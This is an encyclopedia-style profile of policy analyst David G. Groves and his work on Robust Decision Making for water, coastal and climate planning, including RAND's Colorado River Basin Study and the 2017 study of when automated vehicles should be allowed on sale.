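# David G. Groves: Planning Under Deep Uncertainty, from Water Supply to Self-Driving Cars

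## Training and the development of Robust Decision Making, to 2007

David G. Groves is an American policy analyst who studies how governments and public agencies can plan for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. He spent most of his career at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution in Santa Monica, California. He later moved to the World Bank, whose page *David Groves* lists him as a lead climate change specialist. At RAND he helped develop Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that tests a plan against many possible futures instead of a single forecast. He has applied it to rivers, coasts and national climate plans, and in 2017 he and his RAND colleague Nidhi Kalra studied how soon regulators should allow automated vehicles on the road.

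Groves came to policy analysis from the natural sciences. The World Bank's blog profile, also titled *David Groves*, has the fullest record of his education, though it still lists his old RAND posts as current. He earned a B.S. in geological and environmental science and an M.S. in earth systems at Stanford University, an M.S. in atmospheric sciences at the University of Washington, and a Ph.D. in policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. The school, now called the RAND School of Public Policy, is part of RAND, and a committee of its faculty supervises and approves each dissertation.

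### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how the system works or how likely its possible futures are. In *Quantified Scenarios of 2030 California Water Demand*, Groves, Matyac and Hawkins (2005) used the term for uncertainty about both parameters and structure. A planner can put a range around a parameter such as the population growth rate. Structural uncertainty, such as how climate change affects water resources, is harder to handle because the equation itself is in doubt.

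In most quantitative planning, analysts make a best-estimate forecast and recommend the plan that would do best if the forecast is right. In the RAND brief *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper, Groves and colleagues (2013) call this approach "predict-then-act" and accept that it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Under deep uncertainty, however, the parties may argue over the projections and never get to choosing a plan, or they may trust the projections too much and adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

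California's water planners had good reason to worry about this. Earlier state water plans estimated the gap between future supply and demand, then looked for ways to close it. Groves and colleagues pointed out that a wrong estimate is harmful in either direction. The state has already allocated its developed supply in all but the wettest years, so demand above the forecast could cause great social and environmental harm. New supplies are expensive and damage the environment, so building for demand that never arrives is also a serious mistake.

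### How Robust Decision Making works

The foundations of RDM predate Groves's work on it. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper trace RDM to RAND in the early 1990s, when Lempert was studying climate change and Popper was studying the transition of Eastern European communist societies to market economies. Steve Bankes, a RAND computer scientist, was asking how an imperfect computer model could still inform a policy decision, particularly about future wars. The resulting approach uses a model to find out what follows from a set of assumptions, so an analyst can run it on many sets without claiming that any one of them is correct. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) summarized the approach for general readers.

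Groves joined them in turning it into a general procedure. He was second of four authors on *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (Lempert, Groves and colleagues, 2006), published in *Management Science*. They tested the method on pollution control over the 21st century, looking for near-term policies, open to later adjustment, that would help protect both economic growth and the environment. AGCI's profile *David Groves* fairly describes him as a key developer of methods for deep uncertainty, though he did not originate RDM.

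An RDM analysis begins with one or more plans, often including an agency's existing plan. The people involved in the decision work out what they want to achieve, which actions are open to them and which factors are uncertain. Each complete set of assumptions about those factors is called a future. Analysts run each plan through a model once for every future, hundreds or thousands of times in all, and store the results in a database. They then search the database for the conditions under which a plan fails.

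The participants use those conditions to identify possible repairs. If a water plan fails only when rainfall drops and imported water becomes scarce at the same time, the agency might add storage, or it might monitor both trends and commit to acting if they worsen. The participants weigh the cost of each repair against the weakness it removes, revise the plan and test it against the futures again. They stop when they have a robust strategy, a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any one of them. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) described RDM as a useful framework for water agencies adapting to climate change, but listed retooling existing models among the key challenges in using it.

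One common measure of how badly a plan does is regret: how much worse the plan performs in a given future than the best available plan would have performed in that same future. If C(p, f) is the cost of plan p in future f, then

R(p, f) = C(p, f) − min C(q, f),

where the minimum runs over all available plans q. A regret of zero means that no available plan would have been cheaper. The figures below are invented. They show the total cost, in millions of dollars and including the cost of any shortages, of two plans open to a water agency. Plan A relies on imported water, and Plan B spends more on recycling and storage.

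| Future (invented example) | Cost of Plan A | Cost of Plan B | Regret of Plan A | Regret of Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100 | 115 | 0 | 15 |
| Wet | 90 | 110 | 0 | 20 |
| Dry | 240 | 140 | 100 | 0 |

An agency that planned only for the expected future would choose Plan A and save $15 million. But Plan A has a regret of $100 million if the climate turns dry, while Plan B's regret never exceeds $20 million. If the agency can tolerate a regret of up to $25 million, only Plan B is robust.

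The agency can reach this conclusion without settling how likely the dry future is. Plan B has the lower average cost once the chance of a dry future passes 13 to 17 percent, depending on how the remaining probability divides between the expected and wet futures. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can therefore choose the same plan. RDM's developers call this running the analysis backward, because analysts start from the plans and work out which beliefs would favor each one.

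### The dissertation on California water

Groves applied these ideas to California in his dissertation, *New Methods for Identifying Robust Long-Term Water Resources Management Strategies for California* (2006). One archive dates it to September 2005, but RAND issued it on January 30, 2006. The dissertation first documents a model that generates scenarios of the state's future water demand, then tests RDM on a simplified version of the choices facing Southern California.

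The demand model came from a joint project with Scott Matyac and Tom Hawkins of the California Department of Water Resources, who were preparing the state's 2005 water plan. It divides California into ten hydrologic regions and estimates urban, agricultural and environmental demand in each, out to 2030. For a given region and year,

urban demand = Σ (number of units × water use per unit) + other uses,

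where the units are houses, commercial employees, industrial employees and, as a stand-in for public institutions, people. "Other uses" covers losses and deliberate recharge of groundwater. Population grows at a compound rate that the user sets for each region, and housing and employment follow from it. Water use per house depends on price, income, household size and conservation.

The model calculates farm water use from the area of irrigated land, allowing for land that bears more than one crop a year, and the water each crop needs. Its method for the environment is much cruder. It adds a chosen percentage of estimated unmet need to current use, which Groves and colleagues acknowledged was only a placeholder. They deliberately kept the whole model simple so that officials and interested groups could see how it produced a result and change the assumptions.

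The water plan's staff and advisory committee had already written three narrative scenarios of 2030. Quantifying them showed that Less Resource Intensive, the scenario meant to represent a more efficient California, did not mark the low end of possible water demand, because it had the same population growth as Current Trends and higher agricultural demand. Groves and colleagues therefore added a fourth scenario, Low Water Demand.

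| Scenario | Population in 2030 (millions) | Saving from conservation without new policy | Added water for the environment (million acre-feet) | Total demand in the South, 2000 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Trends | 48.1 | 10% | 0.49 | Rises |
| Less Resource Intensive | 48.1 | 15% | 0.99 | Falls |
| More Resource Intensive | 52.3 | 5% | 0 | Rises |
| Low Water Demand | 44.7 | 15% | 1.48 | Falls |

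An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic meters. Statewide urban demand rose in all four scenarios, but by very different amounts: about 3 million acre-feet under Current Trends, about 6 million under More Resource Intensive and less than 1 million under Low Water Demand. Agricultural demand fell in all four. In the southern regions, even the direction of change in total demand was uncertain, which makes it difficult to plan from a single forecast.

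To see what lay behind the household figures, Groves and colleagues split the change in use into parts. If H is the number of households, u is the use per household and the subscript 0 marks the year 2000, then

ΔUse = u₀ΔH + H₀Δu + ΔHΔu.

The first term, the effect of more households at the old rate of use, was between 1.5 and 3 million acre-feet, depending on the scenario. In the Less Resource Intensive and Low Water Demand scenarios, lower use per household offset more than half of that growth. In the other two, use per household barely fell or even rose, because rising incomes counteracted the efficiency gains that both scenarios assumed. Higher prices had little effect. Under Current Trends, the single-family price elasticity was −0.16, so the assumed 20 percent price increase would cut use by only about 3 percent.

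These figures describe demand in an average year if the state adopts no new water policies. They do not show how much new supply California would need, since conservation programs or higher prices could change demand. In *California Water 2030* (2005), Peter Gleick, Heather Cooley and Groves developed a high-efficiency scenario for the state and argued for putting efficiency programs ahead of traditional water management. A later study on the website of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) used the water plan's four demand scenarios for its own projections.

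The demand model contains no supplies or plans, so it cannot show whether a strategy works. To test strategies, Groves applied RDM to managing both supply and demand in Southern California in the second part of the dissertation. He called this representation "stylized", and it is best read as a demonstration of the method rather than advice to a particular agency. His first work advising an agency, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, began in 2007.

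### Finding scenarios in model runs

The committee behind the water plan had chosen its scenarios by consensus, before anyone had a strategy to test against them. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) proposed reversing the order. In their method, later called scenario discovery, the analyst uses statistical analysis of many model runs to find the scenarios that matter most to the choice at hand. They used water management in California as their example.

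The analyst runs one plan through a large number of futures and marks each run as a success or a failure, using a limit on cost or regret. A computer search then looks for a small set of conditions that picks out the failures. In a water model, these might be a drop in rainfall of more than a tenth and imports below a certain level. The search has to balance accuracy against simplicity. A description with a dozen conditions might fit the failures almost perfectly but be too complicated to remember or plan around, while one with a single condition will usually take in many futures in which the plan does well. Once a description is accurate and simple enough, the analyst can give it a name and a story like any other scenario, but readers can trace this one back to the runs to see why it was included.

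Lempert and colleagues describe an example of such a search from outside water planning. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers dropped terrorism coverage for commercial property. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which gave insurers a federal guarantee against losses from very large attacks in return for offering coverage against attacks of all sizes. When the Act came up for renewal in 2007, a central question was whether it would cost taxpayers money or save it. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. Two of them best distinguished the futures in which the Act saved money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 2001, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay.

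The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both assumed that this share would be zero and estimated that the Act would be costly. Almost any other value led to the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the Act. RAND, assessing its own work, says in its brief that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

### The choice of ranges and measures

The main objection to RDM is that it still depends on the analyst's judgment, only at a different step. Someone has to decide how dry the driest future should be and what counts as failure, and these choices can determine the result. In the invented example above, Plan A has no regret if the analyst leaves out the dry future. If the analyst keeps the dry future but scores each plan by the number of futures in which it is cheapest, Plan A wins by two to one. RDM studies have also defined robustness in several ways, which can favor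 different plans. Some look for good performance relative to the alternatives over a wide range of futures, while others accept slightly less than the best possible result to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions, or try to keep options open. Failing in 60 of 100 runs also does not mean that a plan has a 60 percent chance of failing, because the count depends on which futures the analyst chose to run.

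RDM's proponents reply that the method makes these judgments explicit. In the process Lempert and colleagues describe, participants define the goals and uncertainties together and can revisit them after seeing the results. The analysis gives them trade-offs and thresholds instead of the single ranking a conventional study would give. A participant who doubts an assumption can check how far it would have to change before another plan became the better choice.

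This approach is a good answer to disagreement about likelihoods, and the insurance study is its strongest example. The share of losses that Congress might pay cannot fall below zero or rise above 100 percent, so nobody could accuse RAND of picking a convenient range. Future rainfall has no such limits. An analyst can always widen the range, but a wide enough range will include futures in which every affordable plan fails, and the participants must then decide which failures they are willing to risk. To do that, they would probably need a rough idea of which futures are more likely.

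## Water and coastal planning at RAND, 2007 to 2016

After his dissertation, Groves began applying RDM for agencies that were preparing plans. He became a senior policy researcher at RAND and a professor at its graduate school. The World Bank's blog profile also lists him as codirector of the RAND Water and Climate Resilience Center, and AGCI's profile adds the RAND Center on Decision Making Under Uncertainty. Neither profile gives dates for these posts, but *Planning Tool Approach* (Groves, Panis and Wilson, 2021), a Louisiana planning report, lists him as an adjunct at RAND as of August 2021. RAND gave him its Gold Medal Award in 2009 for his work on water planning and its President's Choice Award in 2012 for his work on Louisiana's coastal plan.

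Southern California's water agencies were among the first to use these methods. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district, a large regional supplier, has used them since 2010 to test its long-term plan against climate change and other uncertainties. A much larger application followed on the Colorado River.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

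The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and about 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states, and is also vital to Mexico. Its users have legal rights to more water than it normally carries. A 1922 compact gives 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the four Upper Basin states and the same amount to the three Lower Basin states, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. The total is 16.5 million, while the river's natural flow averaged about 16.4 million over the past century. Shortages stayed limited for decades because the Upper Basin did not use its full share and the reservoirs could hold almost four years of average flow.

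In January 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began a joint study with the seven states. Reclamation first had RAND test RDM on the river, then decided to base the study's analysis of failures and responses on RDM. Groves co-led RAND's support for the study in 2011 and 2012. RAND formally joined the study team in January 2012, according to the abstract of its report, reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013).

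The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) covers 2012 to 2060. Its analysts varied the river's flow, the demand for its water, and the rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the basin's two largest reservoirs. They took future flows from four sources, which they called supply scenarios.

| Supply scenario | Basis | Flow sequences | Share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, 2041–2060, without new measures |
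|---|---|---|---|
| Observed Resampled | Measured flows of about the past 100 years | 103 | 7% |
| Paleo Resampled | Reconstructed flows of nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 | 9% |
| Paleo Conditioned | Wet and dry spells of the long record, with volumes closer to the measured ones | 500 | 16% |
| Downscaled GCM Projected | Climate models | 112 | 44% |

Six demand scenarios put the yearly need for water in 2060 at between 18.1 and 20.4 million acre-feet, including Mexico's share and losses such as evaporation. The existing operating rules, adopted in 2007, were due to expire in 2026. The analysts therefore tried two assumptions, one extending those rules to 2060 and the other replacing them with the "no action" rules that officials had used as a comparison in 2007. Combining everything gave

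1,959 flow sequences × 6 demand scenarios × 2 sets of rules = 23,508 futures.

Reclamation ran each future through its own planning model, which simulates 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month. The study team then scored the results on about 100 measures of water delivery, power, water quality, flood control, recreation and ecology.

Two measures served as overall signs of trouble. For the Lower Basin, the system failed if Lake Mead dropped below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month. For the Upper Basin, it failed if less than 75 million acre-feet passed Lee Ferry, the point in Arizona that divides the two basins, over any ten consecutive years. The 1922 compact forbids the Upper Basin states from depleting the river below that amount.

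### When the system failed

With no new measures, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once between 2012 and 2026 in 13 percent of futures, and at least once between 2041 and 2060 in 40 percent. Across all futures, the lake was below that level in 19 percent of the years in the later period. The Bureau of Reclamation's executive summary mislabels this 19 percent as a share of futures, which makes the problem look less widespread than it was.

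The 19 percent also depends on how the analysts weighted their scenarios. The climate models supplied only 112 of the 1,959 flow sequences, so the team resampled the sequences to give each of the four sources equal weight. The 19 percent is therefore the average of the four figures in the table above. Counting every sequence once would have given about 13 percent, and using only the climate models would have given 44 percent. The Bureau of Reclamation warned readers not to treat its results as probabilities and recommended using them to compare strategies.

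The team next used scenario discovery to find out what the failures had in common. Two conditions described most of the failures at Lee Ferry: an average natural flow below 13.8 million acre-feet a year over the whole period, and a worst eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million. Analysts judge such a description by two ratios:

coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures

density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit the description

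About 190 of every 1,000 futures had a deficit at Lee Ferry at some point. Roughly 186 futures fit the description, and 162 of those had a deficit, so coverage was 85 percent (162 of 190) and density was 87 percent (162 of 186). Demand and operating rules added little to the description. Whether the Upper Basin could meet its obligation depended almost entirely on how much water the river carried.

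Lake Mead was vulnerable to milder conditions, in which flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year overall and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had already occurred in the measured record. In the climate-model futures, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the Lower Basin was at risk even if precipitation stayed at its historical average or rose a few percent.

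Irrigated land shrank across the basin in all six demand scenarios the team used. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that the scenarios should have included growth in irrigated land, given projections of future food needs.

### Four portfolios of responses

Between November 2011 and February 2012, participants and the public submitted more than 150 ideas for closing the gap between supply and demand. The study team condensed them into about 30 options, estimated the cost, yield and timing of many of them, and rated those on 14 other criteria. Together, all the options could in theory supply or save more than 11 million acre-feet a year by 2060. Excluding those that were technically doubtful or unreliable, such as towing icebergs to California, reduced the potential to about 7 million.

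The team then assembled four portfolios. For Portfolio B, it favored options with proven technology and a reliable yield, including ocean desalination and imports from the Missouri or Mississippi River. For Portfolio C, it favored options with low energy use and less environmental harm, including a water bank in which the Upper Basin could store conserved water. Portfolio A combined all the options in B and C, and Portfolio D contained only the options common to both. All four relied heavily on conservation, with up to 1 million acre-feet a year from cities and another million from farms.

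Each portfolio was a list of options that the team had ranked by cost-effectiveness. Each simulated year, the model checked the levels of Lakes Mead and Powell and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, it started the next available option on the list. In a wet future, the basin therefore avoided most of the expense.

| Share of years with a failure, 2041–2060 | No new measures | A | B | C | D |
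|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 19% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Too little water at Lee Ferry | 7% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Upper Basin power generation too low | 18% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Lake Mead too low for shoreline facilities | 57% | 31% | 30% | 37% | 39% |

The portfolios cut the two main kinds of failure by more than half, but they were expensive. Rough, early-stage estimates put the median cost in 2060 at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year in 2012 dollars, depending on the portfolio, if flows resembled those of the past century. In the climate-model futures, the range rose to between $3.6 billion and $5.8 billion. Under the driest conditions, Portfolio C cost less than B and protected the Upper Basin better, while B did better for the Lower Basin.

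Some futures defeated every portfolio. Even with Portfolio A or B in place, Lake Mead was too low in 11 percent of years in the climate-model futures. Evan Bloom, a co-author of RAND's report on the Colorado work, asked in 2015 when managers should conclude that they were in such a future. He modeled a manager who revises a starting belief as new flow measurements arrive, using Bayes' theorem:

P(S | flow) = P(flow | S) × P(S) / P(flow),

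where S is the hypothesis that supply is severely declining. In one of his examples, the manager begins in 2012 with a 25 percent chance of severe decline, a 50 percent chance of milder decline and a 25 percent chance of anything else. Low flows through 2040 rule out the last possibility, but the manager still cannot be sure which kind of decline is under way. Bloom found that once the chance of severe decline reaches about 30 percent, the study's options would probably be inadequate and the basin would need more drastic changes, such as new pricing or water markets. Deciding when to abandon a plan therefore still takes some estimate of likelihoods.

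### The river after 2012

The study did not commit anyone to a portfolio. Reclamation called it a technical foundation for later talks and promised a workshop in early 2013. Reclamation and the states later developed some of the lower-regret options, and in 2019 they adopted drought contingency plans.

The river has since been drier than in much of the range the study considered. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner 2026) reported that flow since 2000 has been about 20 percent below its 20th-century level. In the study's climate-model futures, the median decline over the following 50 years was only about 9 percent. The two periods differ, and the dry spell may end, but the comparison gives no reason to think the study exaggerated the danger.

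Without new measures, Lake Mead fell below 1,050 feet before the end of 2026 in 31 percent of the study's futures. The real lake dropped to about 1,040 feet in 2022, despite the 2019 plans, and Gardner reported a new record low on August 7, 2026. Lake Powell reached a record low about a week later. The 31 percent was not a forecast, and a single outcome cannot confirm or refute it, but planners would have been wrong to dismiss the dry futures as extreme.

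Neither of the study's assumptions about the rules after 2026 came true. The Bureau of Reclamation began work on new rules in June 2023 and evaluated six alternatives. By June 2026 the states were deadlocked (Myskow 2026, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*), and Reclamation announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if they could not agree. The states never reached consensus on long-term operations, according to Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*.

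On August 21, 2026, the federal government issued a Colorado River framework for 2027 to 2036, with detailed guidelines for only the first two years. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) presents this as a way to allow for later agreements among the states and for continued drought. The guidelines raise Arizona's cuts by 48 percent, to 760,000 acre-feet a year, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

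The 2012 study could do little to prevent this deadlock. The team had collected proposals for changing how the basin allocates and governs its water, but did not assess them because they raised legal and policy questions. The portfolios consisted almost entirely of ways to find or save water, so they could be used to estimate the cost of avoiding a shortage but not to decide which states should bear one.

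### Two smaller studies in California

Groves also returned to the California Water Plan, whose 2005 edition had used his demand model. For the Water Plan Update 2013, he worked on a proof-of-concept analysis, which was meant to show that the state could use RDM to test water strategies and did not commit California to any of them.

A full RDM study like the one on the Colorado needs thousands of model runs and a large team, which few local agencies can afford. In *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) tried a simplified version with the El Dorado Irrigation District, a water agency in the Sierra Nevada foothills. They tested the district's existing long-term plan in just over 50 futures, which differed in climate, urban growth and the availability of new supplies.

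The plan was 100 percent reliable in the western part of the district and 94 percent reliable in the east if the climate stayed as it had been and the expected new supplies arrived by 2020. Both figures dropped substantially in many other futures. The west was vulnerable without new supplies from one particular project, regardless of climate or growth. In the east, the plan failed even with those supplies if conditions became only slightly drier than in the past.

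Groves and colleagues found that more efficient urban water use and additional surface storage would reduce some of these weaknesses. They then showed how the district could use its own expectations about future conditions to choose among these remedies. The study gave the district a specific reason to worry about the new project in the west, one that an average reliability figure would not have shown. It was a research demonstration and is not evidence that the district changed its plan.

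### Choosing projects for the Louisiana coast

Coastal Louisiana lost about 4,800 square kilometers of land between 1932 and 2016. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state legislature created the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority and ordered it to write a master plan and update it regularly. Groves led the RAND team that built the authority's Planning Tool for the 2012 edition, a 50-year plan costing about $50 billion.

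The authority had far more candidate projects than it could pay for. Some, such as levees, reduced flood damage, while others rebuilt land. Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012), in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*, describe how the tool chose among them. Other models first estimated what each project would achieve in two scenarios, one with moderate environmental conditions and one with less favorable conditions. The tool then searched for the group of projects that would reduce flood damage and build land the most within the state's limits. In simplified form, leaving out timing and location, the problem is to

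maximize Σ xᵢ(rᵢ + w·lᵢ)

subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and Σ xᵢsᵢ ≤ S.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes project i and 0 if not. Project i reduces expected yearly damage by rᵢ, builds or saves an area lᵢ of land, costs cᵢ and uses an amount sᵢ of sediment. The weight w sets how much land counts compared with damage, B is the budget and S is the available sediment. The sediment limit matters because two marsh projects may both fit the budget but need the same deposit of sand or mud. The tool could also rule out incompatible projects, require or exclude a particular project, or set a minimum result.

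RAND ran it for budgets between $20 billion and $100 billion. Officials and local groups compared the resulting lists and their effects on fisheries, navigation and historic sites, and the authority used these discussions to settle the final plan. The legislature approved the plan unanimously, after several earlier attempts at a coastal plan had made little progress.

Full RDM starts with a plan and searches for futures in which it fails, whereas the Planning Tool started with a scenario and searched for the best plan within it. The team used only two scenarios, so it had no large set of failures to examine through scenario discovery. The tool also evaluated projects largely one at a time, so it could miss interactions between them. Groves and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended testing the plan in more scenarios to make sure the sequence of projects was robust.

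The expected results depended heavily on the scenario. Under moderate conditions, the plan would stop the net loss of land by 2040 and then add land, but under the less favorable conditions the coast would keep shrinking, though more slowly. The abstract of *Louisiana's 2012 Coastal Master Plan* (2018), an overview of the planning process, gives the favorable land result without mentioning that it depends on moderate conditions, but it gives a range of $5.3 billion to $18 billion for the reduction in potential storm-surge damage.

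Louisiana's coastal authority built or funded some projects from the 2012 plan, then used an updated version of the tool in 2017 to set new priorities for another 50 years and $50 billion. For the 2023 plan, Groves and colleagues added a step to search for a set of projects that performs well across all the scenarios considered, which brought the tool closer to RDM. They also split the plan into two periods, so that the models could account for how early projects would change the coast before the tool selected later ones.

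The state does not always finish the projects in its plan. In July 2025 Louisiana canceled the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which had been in its coastal plans since 2012. The project, at about $3 billion, was meant to carry river sediment into eroding wetlands. Planners include projects already built or funded in the landscape they start from, so canceling one this large changes the starting point for later plans. Work on the 2029 edition had already begun. In a May 2025 presentation, Panis (2025) again listed the budget and the location and amount of available sediment among the limits on what the tool could select.

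## The 2017 study of automated vehicles and its later test

Groves began studying automated vehicles with Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at RAND who had worked with him on water planning. She co-wrote the 2013 brief about RDM with Groves and others. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) helped the water utility of Lima, Peru, plan its investments under an uncertain climate and economy. The report's title page lists both of them under a company called Evolving Logic rather than RAND.

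In January 2015, Kalra (2015) argued in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* that relying on human drivers for longer than necessary was too risky. Policymakers often asked Kalra how safe automated vehicles should be before going on sale, and Kalra told TTNews in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that this question prompted the study with Groves.

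The question suited RDM. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), an online tool released with the study, describes the forces behind it as "deeply uncertain". Nobody knew at the time how fast the vehicles would improve, how quickly people would buy them or how much more their owners would travel.

Kalra and Groves used roughly the first half of the cycle that Lempert and colleagues describe, up to the search for conditions in which the policy that appeared best would no longer be the best. They compared three fixed policies and did not revise and retest them.

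### The safety model

The RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS) turns a user's assumptions into yearly road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that it does not predict how fast the technology will spread or improve. The user supplies:

- the growth in miles driven if automated vehicles never arrive
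- the change over time in the safety of other vehicles
- when automated vehicles arrive, and how quickly and how far they spread
- their effect on how much people travel
- their safety at the start and in later years
- whether owners can upgrade vehicles they have already bought

In its simplest form, the calculation for each year is

D = Mₕrₕ + Mₐrₐ,

where D is the number of deaths, M is miles driven, r is deaths per mile, and the subscripts h and a stand for human-driven and automated vehicles. The lives saved are the difference between D and the deaths in a future without automated vehicles.

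In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads over about 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. If vehicles 10 percent safer than the average driver had covered 5 percent of those miles, they would have prevented about 200 deaths (0.05 × 0.10 × 39,345). Vehicles 90 percent safer that covered 80 percent of the miles would have prevented about 28,000.

Extra driving can cancel out a small safety gain. If vehicles that are 10 percent safer lead their owners to drive 12 percent more, deaths rise slightly, because 1.12 × 0.90 is just over 1. Upgrades also matter, because cars stay on the road for many years. Without upgrades, an early model would remain only 10 percent safer long after better ones had gone on sale.

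### Three policies in 500 futures

In *The Enemy of Good*, published in November 2017, Kalra and Groves compared three policies. Improve10 allows automated vehicles to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while Improve75 and Improve90 require them to be 75 and 90 percent safer.

They compared the policies in 500 futures. Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term, sometimes by more than half a million lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports an advantage of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

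RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the futures.

| Assumption or result | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the vehicles become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
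| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Vehicles introduced later spread faster because buyers trust them more, but they still save 520,000 fewer lives. They become nearly perfect at most five years later than vehicles introduced early. Most of the loss comes from how long a country takes to replace its cars. The early vehicles cover 80 percent of all miles by 2060, and the later ones reach that share in 2070.

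### How much depends on improvement

A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that yearly deaths without automated vehicles stay at the 2024 level, that the vehicles' share of miles grows in a straight line to 80 percent and stays there, and that every vehicle receives each safety improvement at once. Suppose also that the early vehicles improve steadily from 10 to 90 percent safer between 2020 and 2035. Early introduction then saves about 830,000 lives by 2070, and late introduction saves about 420,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same as RAND's.

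The next table changes one assumption at a time. These are illustrative figures and did not come from MAVS.

| Assumption about improvement | Lives saved by 2070, sales from 2020 | Lives saved by 2070, waiting for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% safer by 2035 if on sale, by 2040 if not | 830,000 | 420,000 (sales from 2040) |
| Early vehicles stay 10% safer for good | 90,000 | 420,000 (sales from 2040) |
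| 90% safer by 2025, on sale or not | 850,000 | 850,000 (sales from 2025) |

Almost none of the benefit of early introduction comes from the 10 percent safety advantage that qualifies the vehicles for sale. The second row is artificial, since a company able to build the better vehicle would presumably sell it, but it shows that a regulator who adopts Improve10 is betting that the vehicles will keep getting safer. On these assumptions, the early vehicles would have to become about 46 percent safer than human drivers to match the policy of waiting.

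Kalra and Groves expected that progress because developers improve their software largely by exposing it to more roads, weather and odd situations, and a small test fleet accumulates such experience slowly. Kalra compared the vehicles to new human drivers, whom the state licenses at a fairly low standard because they need practice to become good. In a report that TTNews quoted, Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, called the promised fall in deaths "simply speculation" and warned of new dangers while automated and ordinary cars shared the road.

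In the third row, waiting causes no additional deaths, because the vehicles become very safe within five years without going on sale and buyers then adopt them faster. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves noted that deaths under the policies could be comparable if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they judged that combination implausible. Their case against waiting therefore depends heavily on this judgment.

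### Futures outside the 500

A result that holds in all 500 futures is strong evidence that it does not depend on one convenient forecast. It could still fail in other futures, because Kalra and Groves chose the factors and their ranges, and real conditions can fall near the edge of a chosen range, as they did on the Colorado River. RAND revised its article on the automated-vehicle study in December 2017 to clarify the range of futures.

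The most important omission is probably a future in which introducing the vehicles early stops the technology. Kalra told RAND's writer that a backlash against one crash, even one caused by a relatively safe vehicle, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. A user of MAVS could represent this by slowing the spread of the vehicles, but the slowdown would have to depend on the policy, because giving early and late vehicles the same chance of rejection would leave this danger out of the comparison.

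Groves told TTNews that if the public was not ready for deaths involving the first vehicles, "maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years." RAND's two published futures are also 20 years apart. A halt of that length starting soon after 2020 would put the vehicles back on sale around 2040 and erase nearly all of the 520,000-life advantage, although early introduction would still save about as many lives as waiting.

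A permanent halt would be much worse. If early introduction saved 1.1 million lives when it succeeded and none when it failed, and waiting reliably saved 580,000, waiting would save more lives on average once the chance of failure passed 47 percent. That threshold is high, which supports Kalra and Groves's argument, but it would be lower if the wait were shorter. If the vehicles had become nearly perfect by 2030, early introduction followed by a 20-year halt would have saved far fewer lives than waiting.

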